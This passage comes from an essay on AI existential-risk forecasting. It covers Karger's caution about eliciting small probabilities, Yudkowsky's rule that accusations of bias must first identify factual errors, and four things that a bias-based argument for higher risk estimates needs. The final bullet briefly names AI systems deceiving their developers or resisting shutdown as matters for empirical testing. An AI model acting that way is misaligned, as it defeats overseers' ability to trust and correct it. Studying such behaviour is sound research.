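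Karger and colleagues' caution about forecasting unprecedented events applies to both sides. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger adds that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very small probabilities, so the tournament's figures could be too high or too low.

### Facts before psychology

Under the heading "A final caution" in his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky warns readers against misusing what he has taught them. He writes that any true idea a person finds uncomfortable will seem to match at least one psychological error, and asks, "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?" He therefore says that anyone who accuses an opponent of bias should first show which important facts the opponent has wrong.

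He gives the example of a novel in which an asteroid destroys civilisation. A critic could call the book apocalyptic and its author naive about technology, and might be right on both counts. But estimating the yearly chance of an asteroid strike requires studying astronomy and the historical record. He also warns that people who know many biases but look for them only in their opponents become slower to change their minds.

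Yudkowsky had made such a mistake himself. He once put a 90% chance on AI being developed between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 as the most likely year. By the time he wrote the chapter, he thought this forecast was "complete gibberish", because he could not say where the numbers had come from. Discovering the mistake gave him a reason to be less sure of the date, but no reason to move it earlier or later.

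Yudkowsky's rule is too strict for a case like the music contest, where a listener can reasonably discount the father's opinion without finding any error in it. Similarly, people can discount the public's calm about existential risk if there is independent evidence of bias. But discounting an opinion doesn't show that it is false, and Yudkowsky is right to demand facts for that.

Some critics doubt that anyone has enough of those facts. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* considers three ways a forecaster might convince a sceptic: generalising from past cases, deducing a figure from a theory, or offering a personal judgement. It argues that none of the specific probabilities in the policy debate is justified well enough to guide governments. If that is right, the 10% at the start of this section's calculation is weakly supported, and a successful debunking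 only returns people to a number they had little reason to hold. The same criticism would apply if they had started at 0.1%.

Anyone who wants to use bias to argue for a higher estimate therefore has to supply four things:

- **A direction.** Availability can make people too calm or too frightened, so showing that they use it is not enough.
- **A size.** A bias that lowers estimates by a tenth would turn a true 10% into 9%, while one that lowers them tenfold would turn it into 1%.
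- **A reason to think it operates here.** An experiment on AI, with the kind of people whose judgement is in dispute, would be much better than one on oil ponds or causes of death.
- **Independent evidence about the risk.** This could come from tests of whether AI systems deceive their developers or resist being shut down, and of whether the methods for preventing this still work as the systems become more capable.
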